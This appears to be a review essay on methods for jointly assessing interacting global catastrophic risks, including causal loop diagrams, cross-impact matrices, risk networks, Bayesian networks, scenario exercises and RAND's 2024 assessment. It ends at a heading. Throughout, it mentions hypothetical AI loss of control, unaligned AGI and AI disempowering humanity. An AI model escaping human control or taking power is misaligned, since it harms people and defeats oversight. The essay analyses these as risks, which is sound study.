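Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more percentage points, but the future this saves is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk starts at 0.2% as when it starts at 20%.

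The result still holds if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a 20% risk and 50 centuries at 0.2%. Faster growth raises both numbers and widens the gap between the pessimist's answer and the optimist's.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the argument to a single hazard. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in every century, assuming that humanity would otherwise last another million years. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad replaced that assumption with a total existential risk of 20% per century, most of it from other sources,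 and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost stayed at $18 to $50. For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

The biology is the same in each version, so a specialist in pandemics could not choose between them without a view about AI and everything else. This is a strong argument for assessing risks jointly, but it depends on the assumption that almost all the value at stake lies in future centuries. Even if humanity were likely to die out a few centuries later, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone alive would still save some 8 billion people.

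The usual reply is that the present is unusual. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. The risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. With N dangerous centuries, counting this one, and a safe future worth V_safe after them, Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f as:

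Gain = f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe

The result usually depends mostly on the term with V_safe. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human existence, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the gain falls to 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not reach safety whatever anyone does now. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the gain is only 1.6 centuries. The reply therefore holds only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

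Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how wisdom would reduce the risk so much or so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic growth model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend sensibly. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a hostile superintelligence might well reach the settlements too.

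Thorstad leaves aside, for lack of space, the argument that a sufficiently capable and well-behaved AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks. On this view, AI contributes a large share of the present danger, but surviving its arrival could also make all later centuries safer.

### Yearly risks and transitions

Whether AI could play this role depends partly on how its risk is spread over time. Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals or without defences against asteroids. A constant yearly risk q adds up to 1 − (1 − q)^T over T years, so a yearly risk of 0.1% becomes 9.5% over one century and 18.1% over two. A transition risk comes with a particular change, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Waiting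 does not by itself increase this risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

McAleese used this distinction to ask whether delaying superintelligent AI would raise or lower the total risk. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, would remove this risk at a steady pace over about 50 years. Each year of delay would then lower the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point.

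He compared this with the state risks that build up during the delay. Ord puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, or 0.001 percentage points per year. Adding the much smaller natural risks brings the total to about 0.003 points per year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. On his assumptions, however, the benefit would end after about 50 years, when the alignment problem was solved, and waiting a thousand years would add around 3 points of state risk.

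Other new technologies weaken the case for delaying superintelligence. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made risks and other human-made risks combine to about 8% for the century if they are independent, close to his figure for AI. McAleese expects that an aligned superintelligence would help humanity avoid these dangers, so having it sooner could help. If the 8% were spread evenly over the century, each year of delay would add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk, far less than a benefit of 1 point from delay. But the risk may rise suddenly when some technology becomes cheap, and the benefit of alignment research may shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. McAleese therefore thinks that a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise, even if another year might help.

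The result also depends on what happens during the delay. McAleese points out that alignment research becomes more useful as researchers get closer to the systems they need to control, so an early year of delay might achieve less than a later one. Computers would also become cheaper, which might let many more groups build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. If anyone could eventually build one at home, AI would become a lasting state risk, and surviving the first superintelligence might not be enough. McAleese thinks a well-behaved first system could prevent this, and much of the argument for treating AI as a single transition depends on that assumption.

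War's effect on AI risk would matter here even though Ord's direct figure for nuclear war is tiny. With the invented numbers above, a delay that raised the chance of war from 20% to 30% would add 1 point to the risk from AI and cancel one year of alignment progress. McAleese's estimate of 0.003 points omits this effect because it counts only the existential catastrophes that state risks would cause directly.

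### The missing probabilities

All these formulas need probabilities that nobody can measure, and expert estimates can differ enough to reverse the answer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is worth the risk of bringing new biological weapons sooner. He used estimates from a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, debated each other. The experts' forecasts still implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, the experts' figures count against speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth enormously more for the same conclusion to follow.

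Even a precise risk estimate may be wrong, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is the probability of a catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculation gives a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Estimates for a chain of interactions are especially prone to this problem, because each link needs its own argument.

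Interactions also increase the number of estimates required. An analyst needs four probabilities for four independent risks, but fifteen to allow for every possible connection among them. For ten risks, the number rises to 1,023. Analysts can reduce it by assuming that most risks affect each other only through a few links, as they do when they build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. They must still estimate the remaining links. In the war example, they must judge how much more likely an AI catastrophe would be after a great-power war, although no AI catastrophe of that size has ever happened.

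## What methods are used to map and estimate interactions?

Some methods for finding these links and estimating their strength produce a diagram without numbers, while others produce probabilities or a simulated history of the world. For each method, it matters whether anyone has compared its results with real events, whether it can deal with a technology that has no precedent, and whether two teams working separately would reach the same result.

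### Causal loop diagrams

In a causal loop diagram, an arrow runs from one variable to another that it affects. A plus sign on the arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, as when higher food prices lead to more hunger. A minus sign means they move in opposite directions, as when better harvests lead to lower prices. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a feedback loop. The loop reinforces a change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and dampens the change if it has an odd number.

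Most of these diagrams are based on the beliefs of a group of experts. Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021, reprinted in Beard and Hobson's anthology) instead used published evidence to trace how climate change could cause food shortages and, through them, the collapse of societies. No modern society has collapsed as ancient ones did, so they looked for studies of three substitutes for collapse: deaths from starvation, deaths in conflict, and emigration. From about 3,000 publications, they kept 41 that used real data, nearly half of them on conflict. They drew a small diagram for each study and merged these into a large one, reducing about 950 variables to 39 and about 1,150 links to 105. The merged diagram still contains some 32,000 feedback loops. Its thicker lines mark links that more studies support, and its colours mark the methods those studies used.

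The diagram makes gaps in the research easy to see. For example, researchers have mostly used statistics to study the link between hunger and conflict, but interviews and surveys to study the link between hunger and migration, so work on each link could adopt methods from the other. The team also found no study that connected any of the three substitutes to societal collapse itself, so the final step of the path has no direct modern evidence.

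A line's thickness measures how much research exists on a link, but it is easy to misread as the strength of the effect. Merging also affected thickness, because if a study linked world food prices directly to conflict, the team routed that link through national prices, access to food and food insecurity, and thickened every arrow along the way, including steps the study might never have measured. Where studies disagreed about the direction of an effect, the team kept the version with more support. It recorded all these decisions, so a second team could see where it would have chosen differently, but that team would probably still draw a somewhat different map. The diagram contains no delays or thresholds, so nobody can use it alone to work out whether a collapse would happen or how long it would take.

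Diagrams built from past data are of little use for studying the loss of control of an AI system, because nobody has observed this on a catastrophic scale. Analysts can still base the arrows in a diagram on theory. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses systems analysis in this way, tracing how an initial disturbance from AI spreads through connected systems, grows, and finally changes the whole system abruptly. Diagramming an argument makes it easier to inspect and criticise, but adds no evidence for it.

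### Cross-impact matrices

A cross-impact matrix replaces the arrows with scores. The method dates back to at least 1968, when Gordon and Hayward published early experiments cited in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). Experts list events and score how strongly each would affect each of the others. In the invented example below, scores from 0 to 3 show how much the event on the left would raise the chance of the event at the top.

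| | Great-power war | Catastrophic pandemic | Loss of control of AI | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Catastrophic pandemic | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control of AI | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

War scores 3 for its effect on AI because governments at war might rush AI systems into use with little testing. AI scores 3 for its effect on pandemics on the assumption that a system outside human control could help create or release a pathogen. AI has the highest row total, which measures direct influence.

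But war could also make a pandemic more likely indirectly, by making a loss of control of AI more likely. One way to score such a two-step path is to multiply the two scores and divide by 3, so that two top scores in a row count as much as one direct top score. The path from war through AI to a pandemic then scores 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 3. The path from war through a pandemic to AI scores 1 × 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.3. Adding both to war's direct influence of 4 gives 7.3, compared with 6.7 for AI and 3.7 for a pandemic by the same calculation. War now ranks first because it strongly affects AI, the risk with the most direct influence on the others.

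The order depends heavily on the score for war's effect on AI, which no expert can base on past cases:

| Score for war's effect on AI | Total influence of war | Total influence of a pandemic | Total influence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Lowering that score by one point puts AI back in first place. AI would also narrowly come first if the analyst kept the original scores but divided the two-step paths by 6 instead of 3. Multiplying the scores treats a 3 as three times as strong as a 1, which the experts may not have meant.

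Even a reliable ranking of this kind would measure how much each risk affects the others, not how dangerous it is. If a loss of control over AI killed everyone, no later war or pandemic could occur, so the most severe version of the AI risk would score zero for its effect on the other two. Using the matrix to set priorities would therefore put human extinction last.

A later version, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006 as cross-impact balance analysis, looks for scenarios whose parts fit together. Each factor can take several states. Relations between the great powers might be friendly or hostile, for instance, and AI development might be hurried or careful. Experts score how much each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another. The analyst chooses a starting state for every factor and calculates:

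Support for a state = the sum of the scores it receives from the current states of the other factors

Every factor then switches to the state with the most support. The analyst repeats this until nothing changes or the factors cycle through the same states. If hostile relations and hurried development favour each other, they form a stable scenario. Friendly relations and careful development might form another.

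*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies this method to the period from 2025 to 2050 and adds uncertainty and sudden shocks. Simulated panels could make it much cheaper to repeat the scoring and check whether it produces the same matrix. But runs of the same AI model may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups of people.

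*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, recommends that AI companies use cross-impact analysis before especially important decisions, such as whether to release a new model. The review gives theoretical reasons to expect the method to improve forecasts, but found no empirical studies of its accuracy. It also warns that most cross-impact software uses random simulations, which concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. This is a serious drawback for studying global catastrophic risk.

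### Risk networks built from surveys

Fifty risks form 1,225 pairs, too many for a small group to discuss one by one. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) used a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 experts. The experts rated how likely each of 50 risks was to materialise in the next decade, and each chose up to ten pairs they thought influenced each other most. The researchers linked any two risks that at least one expert had paired, which gave 515 links.

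They then built a model that moves forward one month at a time. An inactive risk can start by itself or because an active neighbour sets it off, and an active risk can end. They compare this to a city in which some houses catch fire on their own and others catch fire from the house next door. The chance that an inactive risk becomes active in a given month is:

1 − exp(−a − Σb)

Here a is the risk's own rate, and Σb is the sum of the rates that its active neighbours add. With invented values, if a is 0.01 and two active neighbours each add 0.02, the chance is 4.9%, compared with 1.0% if no neighbour is active.

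To set the rates, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012, which gave them 7,800 data points. The model in which risks could affect each other matched this record significantly better than a version in which they could not. This test is an important strength of the network, because few attempts to map global risks are checked against events at all. But the researchers had tuned the model to the same record, so the match is not a successful forecast.

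Szymanski and colleagues also calculated each risk's contagion potential, the average number of other risks it would set off if it alone were active. Severe income disparity came first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances and rising greenhouse gas emissions. Adding the links between risks improved the fit to history, but ranking the risks by the experts' likelihood scores alone gives nearly the same result, with only fifth place different. A probable reason is that the researchers derived all the rates, including those for contagion, from the same likelihood scores.

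The links also have no direction, so a link between volcanic eruptions and crop failures would imply that a crop failure could cause an eruption. Another team could easily produce a different network. One expert's choice is enough to create a link, so a larger panel would tend to create more links. Teams might also disagree about the months in which a risk as vague as "global governance failure" was active.

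A catastrophe that has never happened, such as a loss of control of AI, would appear in the historical record as 156 inactive months. To include it, the researchers would have to rely on the experts' likelihood score and a formula tuned to events such as fiscal crises.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

With a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient. The analyst enters a probability for every basic cause, calculates the probability of the disaster, and identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would produce it.

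Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus can escape from a laboratory only if a container leaks and an air filter fails in the same year, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that would cause both failures, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled almost all its backup generators at once. An analyst who treats the branches of a tree as independent will miss many of the interactions that joint assessment is supposed to find.

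Engineers can base the lower branches of an industrial fault tree on records of pump and valve failures, which are common enough to count. Advanced AI has no comparable record of catastrophic failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses step-by-step pathways from hazard to harm, mainly to find points where people could intervene. It covers six kinds of catastrophe, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, and a sudden loss of control.

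Estimating the probability of such a pathway is more error-prone than drawing it. A team that divides a route to catastrophe into ten steps and gives each a 50% chance will estimate about 0.1% for the whole route, while a team that divides the same route into five steps at 50% each will estimate about 3%. Both teams may also have missed other routes to the same outcome. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but people often forget this and set the later probabilities too low.

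A Bayesian network can handle common causes more easily. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects and gives each event a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. A computer combines the tables to calculate the chance of any event in the network. It can also estimate the probability of a cause from its effects. For example, an unusual outbreak would raise the estimated probability that a laboratory accident had occurred.

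A standard Bayesian network cannot contain feedback loops. If war makes AI more dangerous and dangerous AI makes war more likely, the analyst has to create separate variables for each year, which greatly increases the number of probabilities to estimate. Nobody can check the network's predictions about global catastrophes against thousands of cases, as doctors can with a diagnostic network. Two teams that agree on every arrow might still reach opposite conclusions because they entered different probabilities.

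### Simulations of linked systems

A simulation starts with data on the initial state of the systems and uses equations or rules to calculate how they change step by step. It can include delays and thresholds, which a causal loop diagram leaves out. An agent-based model simulates many individual people, companies or governments, whose combined behaviour produces large patterns such as a bank run. Liu and Renn trace the concept of systemic risk to the 1950s, when researchers used equilibrium and agent-based models to study problems such as the spread of viruses and ecological breakdown.

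World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, is the best-known simulation of societal collapse. It links population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, but treats the world as one unit. Richards, Lupton and Allwood point out that it therefore omits food trade, war and migration between countries. A researcher using World3 to study a famine could not include export bans.

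In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared World3 with several decades of data and found that two of its scenarios matched closely. One ends in collapse and the other in a milder decline, but they had not yet diverged much. The comparison therefore supports the model's account of the past but does not settle which of the two outcomes to expect.

Good data cannot correct for wrong equations in a simulation. Gambhir, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis*, call this the "Hawkmoth effect". In the better-known butterfly effect, small errors in the starting data grow. In the Hawkmoth effect, the modeller leaves out a process because it hardly matters today, and it later becomes dominant. Advanced AI could be such a process. People using a model of the world economy tuned to data from before 2020 would have had little reason to include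 it.

Teams that write different equations will usually get different results. Running several models side by side can show how much the results depend on the choice of equations, but it will not expose a mistake that all the modellers share.

### Expert judgement and scenario exercises

Every method so far requires human judgement at some stage. Structured expert judgement is meant to collect it more carefully. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Roger Cooke's method adds test questions whose answers the organisers can check, and gives more weight to experts who judged their own uncertainty well. The output is usually a combined estimate and a measure of disagreement.

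The test questions are a real but limited check on the experts. Someone who is good at estimating how far volcanic ash will travel may be bad at estimating how war would affect AI development. Discussion does not always produce agreement either. The forecasts of extinction risk that Clancy used remained far apart after the two groups had debated each other. A combined estimate can hide such disagreement, especially if readers see only the average. In Beard and Hobson's anthology, Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox review methods for quantifying existential hazards and conclude that none is perfect. They recommend using a wider range of methods and applying them more rigorously and openly.

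In a scenario exercise, participants explore what could happen without first deciding how likely it is. ParEvo, an online tool by the evaluation consultant Rick Davies, has participants do this by writing stories together. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously writes a version of what happens next. Everyone then reads all the versions and adds a paragraph to one of them. A story branches when several people continue the same version, and versions that nobody continues are dropped. After several rounds, the participants choose which of the remaining stories they consider most and least likely, and which most and least desirable.

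The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge ran two of the 19 exercises that organisers had completed by mid-2022. In the second, up to ten people wrote for eight rounds and ended with nine stories. Although they had written the stories together, some of them chose as the most likely future a story that others chose as the least likely, and this happened with three different judgements of likelihood in the group.

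Because ParEvo uses stories, it can cover technologies that have never existed, which makes it more flexible than methods that depend on past data. But participants may continue a story because it is exciting, so a dull but likely one can be dropped early. Davies and his co-authors hope that people who have thought about many futures will adapt better to whichever one comes. They do not intend the exercises to predict the future, so an exercise has not failed if two groups write completely different stories. It is less clear whether the exercises help people adapt. Davies and his co-authors describe the evaluation of results as a weak point in futures research generally, and facilitators do not have to report what happened after a ParEvo exercise.

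### A framework from two food and energy crises

Gambhir and colleagues argue that no single method is enough to analyse a crisis that spreads through several systems. They compared ways of analysing food and energy, from informal stories to computer models. Stories could capture factors such as the market power of grain traders, but could not be used to rank possible responses. Models could reveal fast or surprising changes, but often left out politics and the effects of people's reactions. The researchers therefore proposed a procedure that combines both. They derived it by working backwards from two past crises, which they call retrodiction.

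Oil prices rose in 2008, partly because the quality of old oil fields was declining. The higher prices made fertiliser and farm machinery more expensive to use and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel instead of food. A long drought in Australia, financial speculation and export restrictions also pushed up food prices. Economists still disagree about how much many of these factors mattered, but the overall link between energy and food prices is well established. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had not foreseen the rise in food prices even a year earlier.

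The other crisis followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Food prices were already rising because of the recovery from COVID-19 and extreme weather, including floods in Pakistan and drought in the Horn of Africa. The war disrupted supplies of grain and energy, and the two shortages made each other worse. In rich countries, energy can account for 40–50% of the variable costs of growing crops, including the energy used in fertiliser and pesticides. Over 60 million more people were in a food crisis in 2022 than in 2021.

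The framework has seven steps. Assessors can go back to earlier steps or change the order.

| Step | What it brings out in the two crises |
|---|---|
| Describe the systems, their goals and who has power in them | A few large companies control much of the trade in food and energy, while people in importing countries bear the price rises |
| Map the connections | Fertiliser and machinery costs carry energy prices into food prices, and export bans spread the damage |
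| Identify existing, improved and new responses | Governments could build local grain stores, use less gas, and agree to share food and energy in emergencies |
| Assess the trade-offs and weaknesses of each response | New terminals for liquefied gas replace lost supplies but prolong dependence on fossil fuels |
| Develop stories about the future | Assessors can compare how a crisis would unfold with and without an emergency grain agreement |
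| Simulate the risks | Suitable models, where they exist, could estimate how much harm a response would prevent |
| Act, monitor, evaluate and adapt | Governments can track import dependence and take further measures when it passes a set threshold |

Throughout the process, assessors should involve the people most at risk, consider other species and ecosystems, and seek different perspectives. They should also use several kinds of data and method, test their own biases, explain the remaining uncertainty, and make their evidence and methods open to inspection.

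Applying the framework to the two crises shows how responses such as export bans can cause further problems. It also shows that governments improved the monitoring of food supplies after 2008 but did not build enough lasting resilience, which left the world exposed in 2022. Humanitarian funding for food security rose from $3.5 billion in the 2008 crisis to about $12 billion in the later one, but the share of appeals it met fell from 92% to 61%.

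Gambhir and colleagues did not calculate how much each factor contributed to the price rises, how likely either crisis had been, or how many people a different response would have protected. For the simulation step, they described what models could do but did not run one for the two crises. They acknowledge that the framework needs better modelling before it can give governments and businesses the estimates of likelihood and severity they need when money is short.

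They report that the framework could capture a wide range of important forces in the two crises. This is a weak test, because they had designed the steps around those forces. A stronger test would be to apply the framework before a crisis, record its warnings, and compare them with what happened. Some pilot projects have begun. In one, in Ghana's Volta River Basin, officials, food producers, retailers and others mapped how drought, floods, pollution, debt and food prices affect each other. The project found that government measures such as subsidies for seeds and drought-resistant crops had not dealt with the underlying causes. It also found too little data to measure how the risks interact.

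For advanced AI, the researchers give the example of AI's growing role in the energy sector as the climate warms. The example raises sensible questions, such as who controls the technology and whether AI will increase energy demand faster than it helps to develop clean power. None of the questions is about people losing control of an AI system. A team could add one because the framework is flexible, but that flexibility also means two teams could follow all seven steps and produce very different maps.

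The framework comes from a working group of the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), a network of researchers and practitioners, and turns ASRA's approach into a procedure. ASRA's *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024) had set out the broader principles and called for new methods, more data sharing and much more funding. ASRA traces the present polycrisis to shared roots in the rapid growth of industry and technology since the Second World War. It mentions AI briefly, as a technology that may worsen existing risks or create new ones.

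The two documents differ mainly in how much a reader must accept at the outset. ASRA puts justice and "the sanctity of non-human life" at the centre of risk assessment and wants societies to change fundamentally. The framework keeps those commitments but turns most of them into questions that an assessor can answer in more than one way, so someone who doubts that today's crises share the same roots could still use it to trace how gas prices affect bread prices.

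Gambhir and colleagues also compared their framework with eight others on eleven requirements, including attention to power, ecosystems and fundamental change. Only theirs fully met all eleven. The comparison helps show what each framework covers, but the researchers chose the requirements themselves, and the comparison does not show that using their framework leads to better decisions.

### Maps without probabilities

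Qualitative maps can be useful even when nobody can put reliable numbers on them, because they can reveal a missing safeguard or a shared cause that would matter across a wide range of probabilities. For example, a government that discovers its vaccine factories and backup power plants depend on the same port can find a second supply route without knowing the exact chance that the port will close. Maps can also guide monitoring. In the SysRisk approach, developed for Britain's recovery from COVID-19, experts map how risks spread and mark the points where data would give early warning of a crisis.

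Robust decision-making takes this idea further. Analysts test several policies against a wide range of possible futures and look for ones that do reasonably well in most of them, without needing to agree on which future is most likely. Spreading geoengineering equipment across many regions is one such policy.

Some choices still require at least rough estimates. If a government can afford either to reduce the risk of great-power war or to make AI systems safer, a map with arrows between the two shows only that each affects the other. The choice depends on how strong those effects are and how much difference the money would make in each area.

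## What have the main joint assessments found, and where do they place AI?

Several organisations have compared catastrophic risks, mostly without estimating how strongly one affects another. They disagree widely about AI, in large part because their methods differ. In one survey from January 2026, AI ranks 5th, 8th or 30th depending on the question, while researchers working for the US government in 2024 declined to rank it.

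### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, responsible for a study of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They asked RAND, a policy research organisation that runs a research centre for the department, to do the study. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on the six dangers Congress had named: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

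In the Act, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). A permanent worldwide dictatorship would not count as an existential catastrophe under these definitions, though it could count as a global one. Congress also set no minimum number of deaths. Willis and colleagues thought deaths alone were too narrow a measure, because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still stop society from functioning. They also considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of "human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. By these measures, a technology that left everyone alive but powerless could count as catastrophic.

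They concluded that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade:

| Risk | Likelihood | Expected change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | One globally devastating impact every 10 million years or so | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4 °C | Increasing |
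| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single estimate, but strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase | Increasing |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, with little confidence |

The last entry combines two statements that don't quite agree. In their table of trends, Willis and colleagues mark the risk from AI as increasing, but in the text they write that the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence.

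Willis and colleagues name four factors behind these trends: technological change, weak international governance, slow human development, and interactions among the hazards. Each of the first three affects several risks at once. For example, the United Nations reported in 2023 that progress was weak on more than half of its development targets and had stalled or reversed on another 30%. Willis and colleagues reason that such failures could make societies less stable and conflict more likely, which would raise the risks from nuclear war, deliberate pandemics and the misuse of AI.

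The team discusses interactions only briefly. It suggests that a pandemic might leave governments too weak to deflect an asteroid, that warming might spread disease by pushing people and animals into new regions, and that the shock from a very large impact might set off a supervolcano. It doesn't estimate how strong these links are, partly because it deliberately limited its chapters to the direct effects of each hazard. Most interactions are indirect, and the team has low confidence in existing knowledge of the indirect routes to a collapse of civilisation or to human extinction.

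### Evidence instead of probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to want a probability for each catastrophe, but they did not make this their main result. They explain that the evidence is too thin for several of the risks. AI has no precedent, and the last supereruptions happened in the distant past. They also doubted that formal surveys of experts would help much with dangers that are very new or poorly understood. And they thought a list of probabilities would hide how different the risks are, because each figure would rest on a different kind of evidence.

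Some of their own figures illustrate the problem. They put the yearly chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.2% over 30 years. They also cite a study in which 80 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. At face value, that makes the AI catastrophe about 25 times as likely. But the volcano figure comes from the geological record, whereas the AI figure is the opinion of a group in which 32 had expertise in AI and many had studied existential risk. Opinions also vary between surveys. When researchers asked machine learning specialists how likely AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, the median answer was 5% in 2016, 2% in a similar survey in 2019, and 5% again in 2022.

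The team asked the same questions about each risk: how it could unfold, what harm it could do, how people could address it, and how good the evidence is. It did not compare the risks' probabilities. This approach helps officials see which steps towards a catastrophe are well understood and where they could intervene, but it is much less useful for deciding which risk should get more funding. The team's objections are strong reasons not to rank the risks by a single number, but weaker reasons not to give ranges. A range of "negligible to over 80%" for the chance of nuclear war is clearly not a precise estimate, and a similar range for AI would at least have shown how far apart the experts are.

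Willis and colleagues compare the risks on a chart. One axis shows how far the consequences would reach, from regional to global, and the other shows the quality of the evidence. The team placed the entries by judgement and split most risks into several entries. For instance, they separated natural pandemics from deliberate ones, and a supervolcano's local effects from its effects on the atmosphere. AI has one entry for its effects on existing risks and another for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a system with broadly human-level abilities or better that does not act as people intend. This split is useful because a single entry would have mixed present-day problems with a technology that may not exist yet.

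The chart helps match risks with responses. FEMA and other agencies could already start planning for regional dangers that are fairly well understood, such as a small asteroid or stronger hurricanes. Willis and colleagues think the other dangers call for new kinds of response, new institutions, and plans that would work reasonably well in many possible futures. They say nobody can yet describe the threat from artificial general intelligence except through scenarios.

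### RAND on AI

The team considers AI fundamentally different from the other five risks because it has no physical effect of its own. It mainly amplifies other risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and vital infrastructure, or take power away from humans. The team calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", a technical term meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main causes fit together, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes.

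Willis and colleagues take AI's amplification of other risks more seriously than a takeover by AI. They expect people to use AI in dangerous fields such as nuclear weapons, and they list many ways this could go wrong. But they find too little evidence that this added danger would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. They also find "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity in that time, and describe such scenarios as thought exercises. They consider the likelihood over a century unknowable.

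Willis and colleagues point out elsewhere in the report that low confidence is not the same as low probability, so these statements are not a finding that the risk is small. Their judgements also rest on research available in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Some critics think that any standard based on past evidence makes the risks of a new technology harder to establish.

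AI is the only one of the six risks for which the team lists no ways to improve response and recovery. It marks that entry "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. For the other five, it lists measures such as storing food and medicine in case of nuclear war or developing treatments faster in a pandemic. The team also lists nothing for reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe's effects. Its suggestions for AI are all meant to prevent a catastrophe or stop one from developing. They include building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to undo changes to a system that misbehaves.

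This makes sense for a superintelligence that has already defeated humanity, but much less sense if AI mainly amplifies other risks. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, hospitals would need the same vaccines and treatments as in any other pandemic, and the team lists these under pandemics. If a country's power grid failed, people would need food and fuel whether the cause was an AI system or a storm. Uncertainty about the pathways is a reason to prepare for effects that many of them share.

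Besides an assessment, the Act requires officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's operational plans, test it in a national exercise, and update it with what they learn. Willis and colleagues left these tasks to the officials but recommended more research, more international dialogue, and plans for risks on which there is enough evidence. On its own, the last recommendation would put small asteroids ahead of AI, but Willis and colleagues also want governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

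### The World Economic Forum's rankings

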